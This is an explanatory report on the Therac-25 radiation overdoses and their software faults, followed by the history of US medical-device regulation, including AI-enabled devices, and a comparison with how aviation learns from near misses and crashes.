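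At Yakima in January 1987, an operator lined up a patient with the field light and then gave the command that should have returned the turntable to its treatment position. The console showed "beam ready", so he turned the beam on. The display showed no dose, the machine paused, and he pressed P. The patient reported a burning feeling in the chest and later developed stripes like those of the 1985 patient. AECL's tests at first found nothing wrong with the machine. Its engineers spent a week checking the hardware, then examined the software and found a different fault from the one in Tyler.

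### Fast typing and a number that was too small

The Tyler fault was a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of jobs that run at the same time. After the operator entered a prescription, one part of the program moved the turntable to match the chosen mode. Another part set the beam's strength and then adjusted several magnets, which took about eight seconds.

This second part should have started again if the operator changed the mode during those eight seconds, but a coding mistake made it check for changes only while it was setting the first magnet. If the operator changed "x" to "e" after that and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed the corrected prescription. The program appears not to have checked that the turntable and the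 beam agreed.

The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before this happened. With practice, the operator had become fast enough at typing to trigger the fault. The beam was so concentrated that the machine's radiation detectors, called ion chambers, reached their limit and gave a low reading. An operator who trusted the display would therefore conclude that the patient needed more radiation.

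The Yakima fault was a counting error. While the operator prepared a treatment, the program repeated a set-up routine several hundred times. It checked the turntable's position only when a stored number was not zero. The routine added one to this number on each pass, which normally kept it above zero. But the number was stored in a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment, the beam could come on at full strength with the turntable still in the field-light position.

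AECL corrected this by storing a fixed number instead of adding one each time. Leveson and Turner call the counter bug a type of race condition too. Walfish (2013) disagrees in *Handout for CS 439*, because the program would fail in the same way if it did only one job at a time. Walfish seems to be right, and this matters in practice because engineers who searched only for timing conflicts could have missed the counter bug.

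Testing was unlikely to reveal either fault. In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to the book *Safeware*, Leveson (1995) wrote that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. By the rule of three, even 30,000 treatments without an overdose show only that the overdose rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

Nobody has established what caused the other three overdoses. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, thought the counter had probably caused the Hamilton overdose. The details fit, because the display showed no dose in both cases and the field-light position has no ion chamber to measure one. Rose (1994), in *Fatal Dose*, a magazine article based partly on interviews with hospital physicists, states as fact that the counter caused the Hamilton overdose and both of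 those at Yakima. But Leveson and Turner, who think software was probably involved in Hamilton, say there is no way to determine which error caused any of the three, and that it could have been one nobody has found.

### The repair after Hamilton

AECL could not make the Hamilton machine fail again, so its engineers created the electrical error they suspected and found two weaknesses. If one of the turntable's three position switches failed, the computer could receive an ambiguous signal. The pin that locked the turntable could also extend when the turntable was far out of place. The engineers changed the signals so that the computer could still identify the position if any one switch failed, and they added software checks on the turntable's movement.

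In September 1985 AECL told hospitals that its analysis showed at least a 100,000-fold improvement, yet it told the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause of the accident. Leveson and Turner guess that AECL combined the failure probability of a switch, typically about 1 in 100,000, with the probabilities for other safeguards. Such a calculation may be correct for the switches but of little use for predicting overdoses. If software accounted for 99% of the danger, perfect switches would remove at most 1% of it.

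The claim also made the next overdose harder to recognise. The repair had left the software faults in place, and the Yakima machine already had the modified switches when it injured its first patient that December. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, after such a large improvement, the staff did not believe the accelerator could have malfunctioned.

Others recommended better fixes. In September 1985, an independent consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended that AECL add a potentiometer, a sensor that would measure the turntable's position without relying on the computer. Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked AECL for an independent interlock of this kind in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986, citing four further incidents with the turntable. AECL did not install one. The bureau also wanted dose-rate faults to suspend treatment, so that operators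 could not just press P to continue. AECL instead reduced the number of times they could press it from five to three.

An independent turntable interlock would probably have prevented the 1987 overdose at Yakima. It might not have helped in Tyler, where the turntable moved to the position the operator had selected but the beam was wrong. Removing the P key could not have prevented any patient's first exposure, but it might have spared two patients a second. AECL estimated that the 1987 patient received 4,000 to 5,000 rads from each exposure, so about half of the overdose came after the operator pressed P.

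### From a disabled key to a hardware shutdown

On 15 April 1986, four days after the second Tyler overdose, AECL told every hospital to stop using the up-arrow key. Staff were to remove its cap and hold its contacts open with electrical tape or something similar. An operator who made a mistake would have to reset the machine and re-enter the whole prescription.

This was a sensible emergency measure because it blocked the only known way to trigger the fault. But the fault remained in the program, and the machine still relied on software to prevent an overdose. The FDA also objected that AECL had not told hospitals what the defect was or what it could do to a patient. On 2 May the agency declared the Therac-25 defective and required AECL to notify its customers again and submit a corrective action plan.

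AECL sent its first plan on 13 June. It proposed correcting the editing fault and adding a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. The FDA approved of the general direction but asked for a test plan and a detailed account of the software. AECL replied two months later without a test plan, explaining that no single plan existed because it had tested the hardware and software separately and together over many years. It still claimed that its changes would make the machine safer by "many orders of magnitude".

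AECL revised its plan in November, adding a test plan and 12 software changes. The FDA then insisted that all dose-related faults suspend treatment and that AECL repeat rigorous tests whenever it changed the software. AECL submitted a second revision on 22 December.

Hospitals went on treating patients during these exchanges. When the last overdose occurred at Yakima on 17 January 1987, seven months after the first plan, AECL had not yet installed the changes. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes would have prevented the overdose. That claim is questionable because the new shutdown circuit relied on signals from the ion chambers, and no ion chamber was in the beam when the machine was in the field-light position.

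The delay was partly AECL's fault, and the FDA had good reason to ask for documents that a maker of such a machine should already have had. Regulators deserve more criticism for allowing routine treatment to continue while they waited. Gordon Symonds, a physicist at Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau, explained to Rose that telling a hospital not to use the machine meant denying patients their treatment. That was a serious concern, but there were only eleven machines, and regulators could perhaps have pressed AECL to install the hardware first and finish the documents afterwards.

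After the second Yakima overdose, the FDA changed its position and, on 10 February 1987, asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine use of the Therac-25. Canadian regulators did the same. The FDA also required a hardware interlock on the turntable. In an internal memo, a senior FDA official wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The official expected AECL's plan to correct the Tyler faults, but was not confident that the whole system was safe. The FDA also knew by then that some editing keys could start an exposure, and that the program replaced very low prescribed doses with a different value without telling the operator.

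AECL issued its fifth and final revision on 21 July 1987. It corrected the known faults and added protection against unknown ones. An independent circuit stopped the beam after one excessive pulse. Interlocks kept the beam off if the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions, and a potentiometer let operators see the turntable's exact position. All dose-related faults now forced a reset. AECL later planned further hardware interlocks for spreading the electron beam and selecting the energy. An outside consultant had found no errors in the code for these functions, but the code was too complex for the inspection to give much confidence.

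The Therac-20 is good evidence for hardware interlocks. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiotherapy centre, had noticed that his centre's Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever new students started using it, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he traced these failures to the same editing fault. On the Therac-20, independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 differed in other ways, but engineers can rarely compare the same software error with and without an interlock.

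The interlocks had also hidden the error. The fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody found out why until two people had received fatal overdoses from the Therac-25.

Miller wrote in 1987 that the FDA could not be certain that all dangerous software errors were gone, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe. Leveson and Turner's 1993 paper lists no known overdoses after the one at Yakima. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the features worked, because there were few machines and the physicists using them were now alert to the danger.

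### Why the hospitals did not warn each other

In March 1986, AECL's engineers reportedly told Hager in Tyler that they knew of no overdoses. The company had already recalled the machine because of the Hamilton accident, and it had answered Yakima's letter only a month earlier. The Marietta patient had sued the previous November, although AECL told the FDA that it did not receive the lawsuit until March. FDA investigators pointed out that AECL had no way to follow up reports of suspected accidents. That may explain why nobody looked into Marietta, but it hardly explains what the engineers told Hager.

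AECL had to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, but hospitals did not have to report them to anyone until the law changed in 1990, so a hospital's report could go no further than AECL. The FDA apparently did not hear about the Marietta accident until after the Tyler accidents, and it first heard about Tyler from the Texas health department. AECL also gave users incomplete warnings. After the Hamilton accident, it asked four American hospitals in writing to check the turntable before each treatment, but did not mention that a patient had been injured.

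In 1985, Still told colleagues and a professional organisation about the Marietta patient. He told Rose that AECL then phoned to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof.

The hospitals' physicists formed a user group, which first met in the summer of 1986. Everyone present complained about the lack of information, and AECL's representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours. Several hospitals had already added their own safeguards. AECL called an extra interlock in Vancouver redundant, but the users disagreed. Before treating any patients with its machine, a Toronto hospital fitted a device to stop excessive pulses.

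In March 1987 all the users met with AECL and regulators from both countries at a second meeting. They reviewed the six accidents and, according to Symonds, reached a consensus in one day. The users asked to see the software's source code, and AECL refused. They also asked for a printed log to help them diagnose faults, but AECL said the computer had too little memory. Leveson and Turner conclude that the users drove the repair of the Therac-25 and that AECL was slow to respond.

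Leveson notes that the accidents were never officially investigated. The FDA examined AECL's repairs, and lawsuits produced some testimony, but the parties settled before lawyers could question the programmer, who had left AECL in 1986. None of the AECL employees they did question could describe the programmer's education or experience. Leveson and Turner had no detailed information about AECL's software development, management or quality control, so they inferred most of it from letters and other documents.

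Leveson and Turner warn against concluding that a coding error caused the accidents. If that were the whole explanation, the only remedies would be perfect software or no software, which they consider too pessimistic. They also blame AECL's failure to follow up reports, its removal of interlocks, its apparently poor software engineering and its unrealistic risk estimates. Disabling the up-arrow key in April 1986 fixed none of these problems, and nine months later another accident occurred at Yakima when a software counter rolled over to zero.

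## Did medical device rules move from repair to prevention?

American rules for medical devices have moved partway from repair to prevention since the Therac-25 accidents. Hospitals must now report serious harm, and manufacturers must control how they design and change software. But most new devices still reach the market because they resemble an older one, and the FDA relies on manufacturers to find most of the faults that lead to recalls.

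| Year | Change | What it requires | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Safe Medical Devices Act | Hospitals report deaths and serious injuries; manufacturers report corrections that reduce a health risk | Hospitals rarely reported problems |
| 1997 | Quality System regulation takes effect | Manufacturers plan, review and test designs, including changes to software | Powers from the 1990 Act; consistency with international standards |
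| 2002 | FDA guidance on software validation | No new legal duty; explains how to meet the 1997 rule | People asked what the FDA expected |
| 2006 | International standard IEC 62304 | Optional in the US; more dangerous software needs more work | A common method for medical software |
| 2024 | FDA guidance on predetermined change control plans | Optional; manufacturers may make agreed updates without a new review | Frequent updates to AI models |
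| 2026 | Quality Management System Regulation takes effect | Manufacturers follow the international standard ISO 13485, including risk management | Consistency with other countries' rules |

These official reasons don't include any particular accident. The Therac-25 accidents may well have influenced the people who wrote the rules, but the 1990 Act dealt with a failure that affected far more than one machine.

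### Reporting and recalls

When the Therac-25 accidents happened, only manufacturers had to report harm to the FDA. That rule dates from December 1984, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting Regulation History*. An FDA web page, *Medical Devices*, cites a 1986 study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, which found that hospitals reported less than 1% of their device problems to the agency, and that the more serious the problem was, the less likely they were to report it. The GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) says Congress passed the 1990 Act after recognising this gap.

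The *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990* requires a hospital to tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days of learning that a device may have contributed to a patient's death. Hospitals report serious injuries to the manufacturer, and the Act originally required them to send the FDA a summary twice a year. Private parties can't use a report in a lawsuit unless the person who made it knew it was false.

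If these rules had been in force in 1985, the FDA would probably have heard about the Marietta patient by January 1986, more than two months before the first overdose in Tyler. The rules would have helped less in Yakima, because a hospital would report an injury only if it suspected the machine, and the hospital there recorded the cause of its first patient's injury as unknown.

The Act also gave the FDA the power to order a recall. If a device will probably cause serious harm or death, the agency must order the manufacturer to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. After offering a hearing, the agency can extend the order to a recall. In February 1987 the FDA had only asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine use of the Therac-25.

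GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) reports that the FDA has used its power to order recalls four times, for a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution. It has not ordered one since 1992. Manufacturers voluntarily carried out all 3,934 recalls that began between October 2019 and September 2024. The power can still be effective if manufacturers act to avoid an order, but these figures don't show how often that happens.

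The FDA depends heavily on manufacturers, who identified the problem in 96% of those recalls. In 2023 an FDA inspector discovered that a company's warming blankets had burned patients and that the company had not reported the burns. The FDA sent a warning letter the following March, and the company began a recall in December 2024.

More reports have not solved the problem, because someone has to read them, and the FDA receives between two and four million a year. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reread 1,841 reports about AI-enabled devices. In one, a stroke patient stopped breathing during an MRI scan and died, but the manufacturer had classified the event as an injury. FDA officials also told the GAO that they often lack the staff to review manufacturers' progress reports or check in person that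 a recall has worked.

### Design controls and the risk of changing software

Reporting and recalls begin after a device has gone wrong. The more preventive part of the 1990 Act gave the FDA power over design. The agency had had a rule on manufacturing practice since 1978. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) explains that the agency began revising this rule in 1990 to add design controls. The new version took effect in June 1997.

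Design controls require a manufacturer to write down what a device must do, hold at least one formal review of the design, and show that the finished device meets its users' needs. They apply to devices with software in every risk class, and they cover every later change. AECL told the FDA in 1986 that it had no single test plan for the Therac-25, so it very likely would not have met these requirements.

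FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) includes evidence that software changes need close attention. Between 1992 and 1998, the FDA analysed 3,140 recalls and attributed 242 (7.7%) to software. In 192 of these (79%), the defect was introduced by a change made after the software's first release.

This finding matters for ship-and-fix because each update can introduce a new fault as well as remove an old one. Suppose a repair will prevent ten injuries but has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that injures 100 people. The repair is still worth making, since it causes five injuries on average and prevents ten. If the chance is 20%, it causes 20 injuries on average and does more harm than good, but a team that counts only the faults it has fixed would miss this.

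The 79% figure is good evidence against assuming that a repaired program is the old program with one fault fewer, but it doesn't show that a change is more dangerous than a first release. Manufacturers release a program once and may then change it dozens of times, and the FDA did not report how many changes caused no trouble. Some of the changes probably added features instead of repairing faults, and a recall doesn't mean that anyone was hurt.

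Later evidence on device modifications points to the same conclusion, though it mostly concerns hardware. In *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023) followed 373 devices that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. The agency approved 10,776 modifications to these devices, only 1.2% of which were of the type that needs clinical data. Each additional modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall.

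Widely used devices may have both more modifications and more recalls, so the modifications don't necessarily cause the recalls. The connection is fairly clear in one case. In 2010 the FDA approved a design change to a heart pump's bend relief, and in 2012 the pump was recalled under the most serious class because bend reliefs were coming loose.

The FDA guidance tells manufacturers to analyse what even a small change does to the whole program, then retest the parts it could have affected. It warns that because software is so easy to change, managers may think it needs less control than hardware, when it needs more. It also recommends review by people who did not write the software. The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers are legally required to validate their software.

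IEC 62304, the international standard that sorts medical software by the worst harm it could cause, covers maintenance as well as development. Under its first edition, manufacturers choosing a class had to assume that the software would fail. AECL, by contrast, had left programming errors out of its safety analysis. Manufacturers could also move software out of the highest class if hardware made the risk acceptable, which gave them a reason to keep interlocks.

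The FDA's medical device rule that took effect on 2 February 2026 changed less than its new name suggests. It adopts ISO 13485, a standard that other countries' regulators already use, and explicitly requires risk management. The FDA considers the standard's requirements, taken together, substantially similar to those of the old rule.

The harm that design controls have prevented is hard to estimate. MD+DI, a trade magazine, reported a consultancy's estimate that software accounted for nearly 8% of recalls from 2010 to about 2015, almost the same share as in the 1990s. This could mean that the controls made little difference, or that they kept the share from rising as many more devices came to contain software. The consultancy also counted a 214% rise in recalls due to poor control of software changes, but the risk per change is hard to judge without knowing how many changes were made.

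### Clearance by similarity

Design controls govern how a manufacturer develops a device, but the FDA decides separately whether the manufacturer may sell it. Devices that sustain life or pose the greatest risks generally need premarket approval, which requires clinical trials. They make up about 1% of the nearly 3,000 devices the agency authorises each year. Most of the others go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale.

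Under the 1990 Act's definition of substantial equivalence, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also either have the same technological characteristics or come with evidence that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. The FDA may ask for clinical data but doesn't have to.

Similarity between devices can be misleading. The software fault that killed two patients in Tyler on the Therac-25 had only blown fuses on the older Therac-20. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how small differences can also accumulate from one device to the next, until the latest has little in common with the first. It names metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes as well-known failures that researchers have linked to this process.

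A recalled device can usually still serve as a predicate. The Act excludes only devices that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be mislabelled or adulterated, and manufacturers carry out almost all recalls voluntarily.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 510(k) devices that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with identifiable predicates, 56 had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Devices based on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall as devices based on matched predicates with no Class I recall.

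Citing recalled predicates is strongly linked to later recalls, but it accounts for only part of the problem. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which 4,007 had a serious or moderate recall. Citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls was associated with a 9.3-percentage-point increase in the chance of recall, but only about 280 devices (0.8%) cited such predicates. Even if the predicates caused the whole increase, they would explain about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices.

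Direct comparisons of the two routes, which critics often make, can mislead because the routes handle different numbers and kinds of devices. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that 71% of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved 510(k) devices, but most devices take that route. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that 32.0% of devices with premarket approval had a recall within nine years, against 12.6% of 510(k) devices. The FDA reserves premarket approval for the most dangerous devices, so the higher rate does not mean that stricter review makes devices worse. To compare the reviews themselves, researchers would need similar devices that had gone through each.

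Premarket approval also misses many faults. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 devices approved between 2014 and 2023. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 35% of them had a serious recall by July 2025. The median time to recall was 2.6 years, while the main clinical studies had followed patients for a median of six to nine months. A study of that length would miss a fault that takes two years to appear, however carefully the FDA reviewed the results.

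The best defence of 510(k) is that it lets the FDA concentrate on the riskiest devices. The agency has long said it looks for the "least burdensome" way for manufacturers to comply. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports evidence that premarket approval takes longer and costs more, and cites researchers who argue that strict requirements could limit innovation. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* warns that when a device treats a serious condition, patients can lose substantial health benefits while they wait for it.

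These costs are a good argument against requiring premarket approval for every device. The FDA approved 373 original devices that way from 2008 to 2019, or about 31 a year, so adding even a tenth of the 510(k) devices would increase the load roughly tenfold. The costs are a weaker argument for letting manufacturers rely on a predicate with an uncorrected fault, because the FDA could check for such faults without a clinical trial.

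### Approving updates in advance

AI-enabled devices put more strain on this system because their makers want to retrain them often. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety needs a new submission. Waiting for a review each time may leave a known weakness in place, but updating without review may introduce a new one.

The FDA tries to avoid both with a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the original device, and if the FDA accepts it, the manufacturer can make the updates it describes without another submission. Li and colleagues trace the idea from a 2019 discussion paper to final guidance in 2024. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in December 2022.

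A plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its maker might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, test each version on a fixed set of scans, and release a version only if it still finds at least 95% of strokes and raises no more false alarms than before. The company would need a new review if it wanted the program to look for tumours as well.

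This is a sensible response to the FDA's finding about changes after release, because the manufacturer has to agree to a test before it has an update it wants to ship. It is a form of prior approval that still allows iteration. But the FDA approves the test, not each result, so a poor test can let through one bad update after another. CrowdStrike's automatic checker passed the faulty update of July 2024 because the checker was also built on the mistaken assumption about 21 fields.

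The evidence behind the original device matters for the same reason. Li and colleagues found that only about 10% of the public summaries for AI-enabled devices describe a prospective test, one that collects new cases after the study begins. That share has barely changed, although tests at more than one site have become much more common. If a stroke program was tested only on old scans from a few hospitals, an update can meet every target in its plan and still fail on patients elsewhere.

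### Early recalls of AI-enabled devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recall events. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, with 109 events. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period.

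Of the recall events, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. This result attracted the most attention, but it probably exaggerates the difference, because many AI-enabled devices were too new to have had a late recall and a device with several early recalls was counted several times. Lee and colleagues estimated that a device had about a 3.4% chance of recall in its first year and 8.2% within five.

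The study may also have missed problems because it left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. A company that quietly corrects a diagnostic error would look safer than one that announces the correction.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers but remained committed to safe and effective devices. This is a weak rebuttal because Lee and colleagues took their data from the FDA's public records.

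A second study makes the link between recalls and missing evidence look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% for those whose public record did not say.

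After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing information was associated with a 39% higher rate of recall. The plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high, so there may be no effect. Recalls were more clearly associated with hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of standalone programs. Some recalls of "AI-enabled" devices may therefore have had little to do with the AI.

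Both studies included few recalls, and neither can show that a clinical study would have prevented them. Recalls are not the only reason for more testing, because a program can give poor advice for years without being recalled. The title of a 2026 paper describes how little testing there has been: *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

Lee and colleagues suggest granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would work for faults that only wider use can reveal, as long as someone limits the harm in the meantime.

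### Leveson's assessment after 30 years

In 2017, Leveson thought that technology had improved more than thinking about safety since the Therac-25. Machines now keep the detailed logs that Therac-25 users had requested without success. But engineers still replaced hardware interlocks with software, trusted calculated probabilities over experience, and assumed that software was safe if it met its specification. Radiation overdoses had continued, and managers often blamed the operators.

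Leveson called the FDA's original response to the Therac-25 impressive but its later follow-through weak, and said it emphasized reporting accidents more than preventing them. The GAO's findings on recalls support her criticism of the follow-through. She is only partly right about the emphasis, because design controls are preventive and had been in force for 20 years. Those controls have not been sufficient, however, since Mooghali and colleagues traced 72% of the recalls they studied to causes that existed before the devices went on sale.

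Leveson also argued that almost all software accidents come from flawed requirements, meaning that the program does what its makers asked but they asked for the wrong thing. The FDA's count from the 1990s can't test this, because it records when a defect entered the software, not its kind. Ren and colleagues' data fit the argument better. Among the problems that users and manufacturers reported, use of a device in ways its maker had not expected was the most strongly linked to recall, although that estimate was also uncertain.

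Leveson warned that companies may do only what a standard requires, and that standards that prescribe particular techniques soon go out of date. The FDA's 2002 guidance avoids the second problem by letting manufacturers choose their techniques. The guidance is still in use, except for its section on software for production and quality systems, which the FDA has replaced.

Leveson's example of successful prevention is SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy created after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. Its officials may base safety decisions only on verifiable facts, not on estimated probabilities. The Navy had been losing a submarine every three years on average, but in the next 54 years it lost none that SUBSAFE had certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 18. However, the Navy can keep any submarine in port until the evidence is complete, while the FDA oversees more than 190,000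 different devices that other organisations make and use.

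## How did aviation learn to act before the next crash?

Commercial aviation does more than medicine to act on failures before they kill anyone. It learns from mistakes that harmed no one as well as from crashes, and a regulator can order every airline to correct the same fault. But in the winter of 2018–19 the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew of a deadly fault in Boeing's 737 MAX and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing wrote a software update. A second aircraft crashed before the update was ready.

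### A warning that stayed inside one airline

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge in Virginia. The crew had misunderstood what controllers meant when they cleared a flight for its approach. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

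NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to these two events. The FAA started a programme for reporting near misses in May 1975, but pilots had reason not to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

The FAA also offers reporters limited immunity, a protection that the hospital physicist who spoke about the first Therac-25 injury did not have. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine or suspend the pilot if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents, incompetence or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. A federal regulation reproduced by NASA (2016) also stops the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except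 those about accidents or crimes.

### From a report to a corrected chart

In 2023 NASA received a report about Gipper, a radio beacon in airspace managed by the Chicago control centre. Aircraft waiting near a beacon fly an oval called a holding pattern, and a chart shows the pilot which way to turn. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for Gipper. A pilot who followed the pilots' chart could have turned into airspace that the controller was keeping for another aircraft.

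Two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details before removing the reporter's name. In this case NASA sent a notice to the FAA, whose charting staff confirmed the discrepancy, told the Chicago centre, and said the charts should be correct by 5 October. NASA could not have changed the charts itself, so prevention depended on getting the report to an office that had the authority to correct them and would use it.

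The same year, someone reported confusing markings near a runway at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standard but agreed they might be hard to see in bad weather. It decided to repaint the X on the closed pavement, making it larger and closer to the runway.

Airlines run similar programmes. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew that mistakenly landed on a taxiway in 2017, at an airport with no control tower. The crew reported it voluntarily and explained that they could see only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. If an inspector had only punished the crew, the next crew might have made the same mistake.

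By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA also puts anonymous versions of many other reports in a public database that researchers, airlines and regulators can search. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the system as an example for reporting AI incidents.

### Investigators and orders

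US law gives crash investigations to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In the 1970s, Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, because an agency that has approved an aircraft may be reluctant to find fault with its own approval. The board looks for the probable cause and does not assign blame or legal liability. Courts may not admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. International rules also make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation. The Therac-25 accidents, by contrast, never had an official investigation.

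The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can require them by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, modify or operate an aircraft in a certain way. Airlines may not fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. The FAA issues directives routinely, whereas the medical device regulator has ordered only four recalls. If a danger is too urgent to wait for a repair, the FAA can ground every aircraft of the affected type.

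### Software rules that depend on severity

Regulators also examine software before an aircraft carries passengers. Their main standard is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a piece of software failed. The worse the effect, the more objectives the developers must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
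|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft or many deaths | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor: slight inconvenience | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

Higher levels also require stricter tests and more checks by people who did not write the code. For example, if a Level A program acts only when the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, testers must show that changing either condition alone changes what the program does.

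Under the standard, developers must provide evidence that they wrote down their requirements, built what the requirements described and tested the result. They do not have to measure a failure rate, which is sensible because it would take many years of testing to confirm that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. The requirements and the severity rating come from an earlier analysis of the whole aircraft, so if that analysis is wrong, a team can meet every objective and still produce a program that crashes the aircraft.

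### How much of the improvement can the system claim?

Flying has become far safer. Werfelman (2024) reports on a study that found that a passenger's risk of dying on a scheduled flight roughly halved each decade for five decades, a 32-fold reduction. Accidents, most of which kill nobody, have also become rarer. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026) gives a rate of one per 268,703 flights in 2005 and one per 760,000 in 2025.

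These trends are weak evidence for the effect of any one part of the system, because engines, radar, simulators and weather forecasts improved over the same decades. If confidential reporting had a large effect, the decline might have accelerated after 1976. The study describes a steady decline, although the effect of a programme that grew slowly would be hard to see.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team is a better test because its target was set in advance. In the 30 months to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission then called for cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, and government, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the team to pursue that goal.

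The team began with crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground. Its analysts reconstructed ten well-documented accidents step by step and listed everything that had gone wrong, including problems the official investigators might not have mentioned. This produced 106 possible remedies. A second group considered whether each was practical and affordable, and combined the best into a few projects. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, wrote in AeroSafety World (2007) that the team had adopted 65 projects across all types of accident and completed 40. The team later began to look for risks in incidents too, instead of waiting for a crash.

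Matthews reported that the projects had reduced the risk by 73%, but this was a modelled estimate of what the team expected its work to achieve. Analysts went through past accidents, judged how likely each project would have been to prevent each one, and adjusted for how far airlines had carried the projects out. The FAA later reported an observed fall of 83% in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008, which it also credits to new aircraft, regulations and other activities. This was a different measure from the original target, which, according to GAO, was for the number of fatal accidents per million flight hours rather than a passenger's risk of death.

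Suppose the long trend alone would have halved the risk over those ten years. The risk actually fell to 17% of its original level, about two-thirds lower than the 50% the trend would have left, so the team probably deserves some of the credit. But fatal crashes are so rare that one more or one fewer can change the figures a lot, and the campaign began after an unusually bad run of accidents. The team allowed for this partly by using accidents from a whole decade, 1987 to 1996, as its baseline.

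Terrain warning systems may explain much of the fall. They compare the aircraft's position with a map of the ground and warn the crew to climb if the aircraft is too close. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) stated that no aircraft with a working system had ever had such a crash. Pilots' reports still helped, because they showed that some crews were getting so many false warnings that they had begun to distrust the warnings. The team adopted two measures to reduce false warnings, and reports of them declined.

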